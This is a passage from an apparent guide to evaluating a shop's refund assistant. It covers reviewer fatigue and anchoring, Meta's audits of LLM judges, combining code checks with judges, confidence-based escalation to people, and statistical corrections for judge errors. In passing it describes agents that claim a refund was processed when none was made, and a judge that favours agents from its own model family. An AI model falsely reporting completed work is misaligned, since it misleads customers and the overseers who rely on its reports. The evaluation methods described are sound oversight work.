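Even a much higher rate wouldn't show that AI can do a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, while much professional work isn't. A rate of 100% may also be too much to expect, because one good professional's work will sometimes be judged worse than another's.

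### Fatigue and anchoring

Anthropic lists fatigue among the weaknesses of reading transcripts by hand but gives no figures on its effect. The shop can measure the effect by mixing conversations with known labels into the reviewers' work and comparing reviewers' accuracy on them at the start and end of a session. It should also shuffle the old and new assistants' conversations together. If reviewers grade all of the old assistant's conversations in the morning and all of the new one's in the afternoon, fatigue could look like a difference between the versions.

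Meta puts unannounced test cases like these into its reviewers' normal work, and tests reviewers every two weeks on conversations with carefully checked labels. Because of these tests, Meta has reassigned reviewers more than 70 times. On one product, reviewers were finding only 24% of the conversations in which the business's information had a gap, so a report based on their labels would have missed about three quarters of them. After an investigation, they found 81%. Luo and Gao don't attribute the lapse to fatigue, and unclear guidelines could also have caused it.

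Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first judgment one sees. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 20 of 100 conversations. A reviewer who doesn't know its verdicts might find 16 of these mistakes, while one who sees "pass" might find only 8. The second reviewer would then estimate the judge's accuracy at 92%, when it is actually 80%.

To reduce this risk, Meta's judge and its first reviewer label each conversation independently. If they agree, their label stands. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Top annotators then audit a sample of the decisions. Luo and Gao cite reducing anchoring as a reason for the blind first review, but they didn't measure whether it helped.

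The second reviewer isn't blind, so a persuasive explanation from the judge may still influence them too much. Mistakes that the judge and the first reviewer share also go undetected, so the shop should audit some conversations on which those two agree.

Wang and colleagues had a related problem in OSWorld-Pro. At first, reviewers gave feedback on another person's labels. They were good at pointing out particular mistakes but found it hard to give complete feedback on such long runs. The team therefore switched to independent labels, with software highlighting the differences. Independent labeling takes much more work, so it makes most sense for labels that will serve as a standard for other graders.

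Husain and Shankar describe a review screen that shows the automatic grader's verdict. Showing the verdict helps reviewers find problems quickly, but the shop should hide it when collecting labels to test the grader.

### Meta's audits

Luo and Gao report that Meta audited a panel of judges that had been in use for more than a year. Auditors checked the panel's verdicts on real conversations, and the researchers scored the panel by subtracting its false-positive rate from its true-positive rate. Scores range from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows the panel's scores for detecting agent failures and gaps in the business's information.

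| Audit | Agent failures | Information gaps |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last reported | 0.550 | 0.686 |
| Human comparison at the last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

At its first audit, Meta's panel was about as likely to report an agent failure in a good conversation as in a bad one. Nobody had noticed, because the measures for its individual parts looked acceptable and the people working alongside it had been making up for its errors. Anthropic's guide says occasional human review is enough once a grading system is robust. Meta's experience shows that a system can seem robust for a year without being so, and that a team can only discover this by auditing the final verdicts.

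The scores rose a lot, but the study can't show why, because Meta revised its guidelines, released new judges, trained its reviewers and changed the sample of audited conversations during the same period. If the later samples were easier, part of the increase came from the change in sample rather than real improvement.

Luo and Gao tracked people and judges continuously for four and a half months, for one agent in one region, and the scores of both rose. Over the next ten weeks, the scores stayed roughly level, except that the judges lost about two fifths of their gain on information gaps. After that, the reviewers' labels matched the auditors' exactly.

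Luo and Gao treat this as a breakdown of the measurement, not as perfect work by the reviewers. They don't explain the breakdown, but one possible cause is that the auditors had begun to accept the reviewers' labels. Seeing the earlier label may anchor an auditor, just as seeing a judge's verdict may anchor a reviewer.

### People, judges or both

Luo and Gao also compared three ways of deciding whether an agent had completed its task: people alone, the judge alone, and Meta's combined procedure. Precision is the share of "completed" labels that were correct, and recall is the share of completed tasks that received that label. The last column shows the results on the scale used in the audits.

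| Agent and method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Score from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, people | 51.3% | 73.1% | 67.9% | 0.38 |
| A, judge | 66.7% | 53.8% | 75.6% | 0.40 |
| A, combined | 71.4% | 76.9% | 82.1% | 0.62 |
| B, people | 56.1% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 0.35 |
| B, judge | 55.8% | 68.6% | 75.0% | 0.46 |
| B, combined | 67.6% | 71.4% | 81.7% | 0.57 |

The combined procedure did best on every measure for both agents. People alone did worse than their accuracy suggests. Judging from the figures, agent A had completed only about a third of its tasks, so labelling every task "not completed" would have been right 67% of the time, almost as often as the reviewers were. The reviewers found most of the completed tasks, but nearly half of their "completed" labels were wrong.

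Luo and Gao give no confidence intervals, so the combined procedure's lead over the judge is less certain than it looks. The percentages for agent A match a sample of 78 conversations in which the combined procedure made 14 errors and the judge made 19. If that was the sample, the difference is five conversations and could easily be due to chance. The similar result for agent B makes chance less likely, but both agents belong to the same company.

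The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of using a judge. The combined procedure sends disputed conversations to a stronger reviewer, and two people might have done equally well if their disputes had gone to the same kind of reviewer. The shop could test this by having two people and a judge independently label 200 refund conversations. An expert would then settle the disagreements between the two people and, separately, those between one person and the judge. If both procedures are equally accurate when checked against a careful audit, the judge is still worth using because it saves the second person's time.

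## Combining code, model judges and human review

A team that uses code checks, model judges and human reviewers has to decide how to combine them. Code can filter runs before a model judge reads them, or give the judge evidence. Several graders can also give separate verdicts, which a rule then combines, and people can review the cases that are hard for automatic graders.

### Code before a judge

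In the simplest arrangement, a program checks everything that has a definite answer, and the judge reads only the runs that pass. In the headphones example, the program fails any run that doesn't end with exactly one 90-dollar refund. The judge then decides whether the assistant explained the refund correctly. If 200 of 1,000 test runs fail the first check, the shop makes 200 fewer judge calls.

If the program wrongly rejects a run, the judge can't correct the mistake. If the program fails 5% of good runs because the assistant worded the reason for the return differently, even a perfect assistant scores no more than 95%. A person should therefore read a sample of the rejected runs. A filter that picks out suspicious messages for the judge can make the opposite mistake and let bad messages through, such as the leaks that PAC-Bench's keyword rule would miss.

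### Code as evidence for a judge

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that act on photos and screenshots in simulated apps. A program compares the apps' databases before and after each run and lists what changed. The judge receives this list with the conversation, the images and the tool results. It is instructed to trust the tool results and the database but not the agent's own claims. In the shop's case, the judge would see the message "Your refund has been processed" but no refund in the database.

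Three experts labelled 100 runs using the same information as the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judge agreed with the majority of experts on 86 runs. It wrongly passed only 2 of the 56 runs that the experts failed, but it wrongly failed 12 of the 44 that they passed. The low number of wrong passes is encouraging, given that Advani found judges were poor at spotting false claims of success. However, Ma and colleagues didn't test the judge without showing it the database changes, so it isn't clear how much seeing them helped.

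This arrangement makes the judge depend on the program. If the program compares the table of orders but not the table of payments, the judge's input won't show a second payment. The judge may also miss one line in a long list of changes. When code alone can answer a question, such as how much money the customer received, its answer should be final.

### Joining separate verdicts

Graders can also work independently, with a rule that combines their verdicts. Meta's AND and OR rules for sorting conversations into end states are an elaborate example.

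The rule for combining graders can require a run to pass every grader or add up weighted scores, and the choice can change which agent comes out ahead. In MM-ToolSandBox, a judge answers five yes/no questions about the main action, the details of the request, the use of tools, side effects and the accuracy of the information, and a run succeeds only if all five answers are yes. A program separately gives partial credit for how close the final database is to the correct one. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.5 on closeness, at 0.865 to 0.848, but it succeeded in only 41.5% of runs, compared with 48.8% for Opus. For each model, about half the runs that scored at least 0.8 on closeness failed the judge's test, usually because of a wrong detail or an unrequested change. For example, a $90 refund to the wrong card would score well on closeness even though it is useless to the customer.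 The shop should require a pass on everything that could cost a customer money, and use weights only for qualities such as tone and brevity.

Combining verdicts also changes the error rates. Suppose a code check and a judge each accept 90% of correct runs and 20% of incorrect ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Correct runs accepted (TPR) | Incorrect runs accepted (FPR) | TPR − FPR |
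|---|---|---|---|
| One grader alone | 90% | 20% | 0.70 |
| Both must accept | 81% | 4% | 0.77 |
| Either may accept | 99% | 36% | 0.63 |

Meta's audits score graders by TPR − FPR (Youden's J), which measures how well a grader separates good runs from bad ones. Requiring both graders to accept a run gives the highest score here, but it also rejects nearly twice as many correct runs as one grader alone. The benefit disappears if both graders make the same mistakes.

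### Sending uncertain cases to people

Meta's reviewers label each sampled conversation before anyone knows whether the judge disagrees. Another procedure reduces human review by asking people only when the judge is unsure. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a version that guarantees a level of agreement with people. The judge chooses between two replies, and a program calculates the judge's confidence. If it reaches a threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the case goes to a stronger judge, and if no judge is confident enough, it goes to a person.

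The threshold comes from a calibration set of cases with human labels, usually 500 in their experiments:

1. Start with a high threshold and select the calibration cases that reach it.
2. Count how often the judge disagrees with people on those cases.
3. Calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement, allowing for chance.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and keep the last one before the limit exceeds the rate the developer will accept.

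Suppose the shop will accept 10% disagreement. At one threshold, 200 cases qualify and the judge is wrong on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper limit is about 9%, so the shop can go lower. At the next threshold, 250 cases qualify and the judge is wrong on 20. That is only 8%, but the upper limit is about 11%, so the shop keeps the earlier threshold. The guarantee is:

P(judge agrees with people, given confidence ≥ threshold) ≥ 1 − α

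Here α is the accepted rate of disagreement. The guarantee can fail if the calibration set happens to be unrepresentative, and the developer sets the chance of failure in advance, for example at 10%.

Model judges tend to be overconfident, so Jung and colleagues gave the judge example labels from several human annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This roughly halved the gap between GPT-4 Turbo's confidence and its actual agreement with people. They also tested a chain of three judges, from the small Mistral 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two replies. With a target of 85% agreement with people, the chain decided 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data.

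A higher target leaves more work for people. In a cheaper version of the chain, raising the target from 80% to 85% increased the undecided share from 22% to 39%. The undecided cases are also harder for people, who agreed with the majority 82% of the time on them and 90% on the others. The shop should therefore send undecided cases to someone with the authority to interpret the policy, not to the next available reviewer.

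The guarantee depends on three assumptions. First, the calibration cases must be a random sample of the kind of cases the judge will face. When Jung and colleagues used different chatbots for calibration and testing, agreement still met the target more than 90% of the time, but a change in the shop's policy could have a larger effect. Second, the procedure treats the majority of human labels as the truth. Third, higher confidence has to mean higher agreement. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* that this relation weakens when a judge picks the best of many replies. They measured how often a higher confidence threshold went with lower agreement, on a scale where 0 is a perfect order and 0.5 is random. For one judge of summaries, the figure rose from 0.14 with 5 candidates to 0.34 with 20.

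Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average. If one refund in ten is for store credit, 90% agreement overall could mean 94% on ordinary refunds and 54% on those for store credit. The shop should check common types of request separately.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) adapts the procedure to verdicts of correct or incorrect. An uncertain judge searches the web and tries again, then leaves the case for a person if it is still uncertain. For the shop, the extra evidence would be the payment record and the refund policy. The proof covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the standard procedure picks the best pair of thresholds from many on the same data. The paper therefore also reports a stricter version that accounts for this selection.

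### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

A threshold limits the errors in the verdicts that a judge keeps, but those verdicts come from the easier cases, so they don't give the assistant's overall success rate. To estimate that rate, the shop can let the judge grade every case and then correct the total. Collot and colleagues' equation for the measured rate is equivalent to:

observed rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true rate

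Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.2, and the judge passes 55% of the old assistant's conversations and 62% of the new one's. The true pass rate is (0.55 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 50%, for the old assistant and (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 60%, for the new one. The judge's scores show a 7-point improvement when the true improvement is 10 points.

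Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct the results of screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval that covers both the sample of conversations and the estimates of TPR and FPR. Leaving out small adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

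Here p is the observed rate in n judged conversations, θ is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good conversations that people labelled to measure the judge. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² makes the corrected rate very uncertain when the judge is weak. The table applies the formula to 1,000 judged conversations with a true success rate of 50%, using labels for 100 good and 100 bad conversations.

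| TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | ±5 |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.70 | ±8 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 | ±18 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | ±37 |

If the shop ignored the judge and had people label 200 random conversations, the interval would be ±7 points. With this formula, only the first judge in the table gives a narrower interval. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives the general condition for a judge to improve on the human labels alone. If the judge errs equally often on good and bad cases, its TPR − FPR must be at least 0.71 when the true rate is 50%, and at least about 0.86 when it is 90%. None of seven judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, though GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier set of comparisons.

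The MM-ToolSandBox results illustrate this uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 48.8% of runs according to the Claude judge and 58.5% according to a judge using the open-weight model Qwen 3.5. Correcting for each judge's error rates on the 100 labelled runs changes these figures to about 65% (roughly ±15 points) for the Claude judge and 54% (roughly ±11 points) for the Qwen judge. The correction reverses which judge gives the higher figure, and the intervals overlap. One hundred labels are too few to determine whether Opus succeeds in half of the runs or two thirds.

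### When the error rates differ between systems

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the labelled cases and on the cases it scores. Suppose both versions of the shop's assistant have a true success rate of 50%, but the new version's mistakes sound more convincing, so the judge accepts 30% of them instead of 20%. The observed rates are 55% and 60%. If the shop corrects both with the old error rates, it gets 50% and 57%, even though the new version is no better.

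*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case with real data. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a TPR − FPR of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49, so the correction increased the error while still appearing precise. With separate error rates, the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, which was wide enough to show that the judge's scores couldn't establish which model was more accurate.

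Fiedler recommends reporting TPR, FPR and their difference for each system, with intervals. A clear difference between the systems rules out shared error rates, but finding no clear difference doesn't prove that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and their error rates didn't differ significantly, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind.

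Such differences can arise when the judge and the agent come from the same model family. In MM-ToolSandBox, the Qwen judge scored Qwen agents 6.8 points higher than a Gemini judge did, but it scored other agents only 1.3 points higher.

### A few human labels and many judge labels

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the human labels more directly. People label a small random sample of the assistant's conversations, and the judge grades both that sample and a much larger one. The estimate is:

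success rate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other conversations − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose people pass 58 of 100 sampled conversations. The judge passes 63 of the same 100 and 62% of 2,000 others. The sample therefore seems slightly better than the rest, and with λ = 1 the estimate is 58 + (62 − 63), or 57%. The judge's pass rate on the sample is five points too high, but this bias cancels out because the formula uses only the difference between the judge's two pass rates.

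The weight λ determines how much the judge counts. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased, and a good choice of λ makes it at least as precise as the human labels alone. If the judge is useless, the best λ is 0 and only the human labels count, whereas the correction formula has no such protection against a useless judge.

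The method saves labels because the differences between human and judge verdicts usually vary less than the human verdicts themselves. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance for λ = 1. If half of the conversations are good and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, the interval is ±9.8 points with 100 human labels alone and ±7.8 points with 2,000 judge verdicts added.

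In Fiedler's biology test, prediction-powered inference was the only method that put Gemma ahead, though its estimate of 15 points was too high. Each model needed its own human labels. The labels must also come from a sample with the same true success rate as the conversations being scored. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows in simulations that the prediction-powered estimate becomes biased if the two rates differ, while the correction formula still works as long as TPR and FPR stay the same. The shop should use prediction-powered inference with a fresh random sample, and keep the correction formula for when it has only an older labelled set and good reason to believe that the judge's error rates haven't changed.

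The conversations that an uncertain judge passes to people aren't a random sample, so the shop can't simply add the labels to its estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most versions of the method assume the choice of cases doesn't depend on earlier results. Some newer versions drop this assumption. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a related estimator that works with unequal chances of selection, provided that the evaluator sets them. A labelled conversation with a 10% chance of selection then counts ten times, and one with a 1% chance counts a hundred times.

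### How many human labels the shop needs

Kim also derives a formula for planning the number of labels:

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (N/n − 1) × (1 − R²)]

Here n* is the number of human labels that would be enough without a judge, n is the number needed with one, N is the number of conversations the judge grades, and R² is the squared correlation between human and judge ratings. In Kim's example, R² is 0.70 and the judge grades 2,000 cases, so 65 human labels are enough instead of 200. The number of human labels needed can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here, however many cases the judge grades.

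The shop would probably save less. Suppose it has 8,000 refund conversations a month and handles 90% of them properly, and its judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2. Those figures give an R² of about 0.31. To estimate the success rate to within about 4 points, the shop needs 200 human labels without the judge and about 140 with it. A better judge, with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, would reduce that to about 80. To get within 2 points, the shop would need more than 600 labels even with the first judge.

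If the judge grades only 2,000 of the 8,000 conversations, the shop needs just three more human labels. Judging all 8,000 is therefore worth the money only if the shop wants to find and fix individual failures.

Kim suggests labelling more cases of the kinds on which the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. This saved up to 13% of the labels when the judge was good on one kind and bad on another, but barely 2% when the contrast was smaller. The R² has to be estimated from a pilot sample, and if the pilot overestimates it, the planned number of labels will be too low.

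### A plan for the refund assistant

These calculations lead to a plan for the shop's three refund agents, with sizes suited to 8,000 conversations a month. There is no standard share of traffic for people to review, and Luo and Gao base the amount of auditing on the evidence they need.

| Level | Before each release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Single replies | Four versions of each common question, six tries each; code checks amounts, and a judge with the refund policy checks explanations | Code checks every reply for amounts above 100 dollars |
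| Each agent's run | 50 tasks, including refusals, five runs each from a clean database; code compares databases and checks fixed rules | Code compares every announced refund with the payment records |
| The three agents together | On the same runs, code checks handover notes and the total refunded; a judge checks that the notes preserve the request | Code checks every handover and total; a judge reads the notes when a case fails |
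| Whole conversations | 200 conversations with simulated customers; judges look for broken promises and repeated questions; people play a few dozen customers before major releases | Judges read a random quarter; people label 140 random conversations a month; a random sample of customers gets two survey questions |

The shop should stop a release if, in any test run, the system pays twice, exceeds the limit, refunds the wrong order or opens another customer's records. For everything else, the shop compares the new version with the old one on the same tasks, and a person reads the conversations where their results differ. Live traffic is too imprecise to show small differences between versions, because with 140 labels for each version, the interval for the difference is about ±6 points.

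After release, code checks all the traffic because running it costs almost nothing. Four yes/no model judges reading 2,000 conversations of 10,000 tokens each would cost between $12 and $400 a month at the April 2026 prices that Norman and colleagues list. The 140 randomly chosen conversations that people review are 1.75% of the traffic.

People also read any conversation that a customer complains about, on which the judge's repeated votes disagree, or that a judge passes although the payment record is wrong. They do this to help the customer and find new kinds of failure. The shop keeps the labels from these reviews out of the monthly success rate.

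The random sample works well for evaluating the assistant but poorly for evaluating the judge. If the assistant succeeds 90% of the time, only about 14 of the 140 conversations will be failures, far too few to estimate the judge's false-positive rate. The shop therefore also needs a reference set of about 100 good and 100 bad conversations, with the bad ones taken from complaints, failed tests and earlier reviews. This set can have a much higher share of failures than live traffic because TPR is measured only on the good conversations and FPR only on the bad ones.

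Luo and Gao advise measuring the judge again after any change to the product, the traffic, the guidelines, the reference labels, the judge's prompt or its underlying model. The work depends on what has changed:

| Change | What the shop does |
|---|---|
| The judge's prompt or model | Reruns the judge on the reference set; the human labels stay valid |
| The assistant's prompt or model | Labels new conversations from the new version and compares TPR and FPR with the old values |
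| The refund policy or the criteria | Relabels the affected conversations, then reruns the judge |
| New products, languages or kinds of request | Labels a separate sample of the new traffic |
| Nothing that the shop knows of | Compares the judge with people on each monthly sample |

The last check matters because a judge can fail unnoticed, as happened at Meta. If the gap between the judge's pass rate and the human pass rate changes by more than chance would explain, the shop should report only the human rate until it finds the cause.
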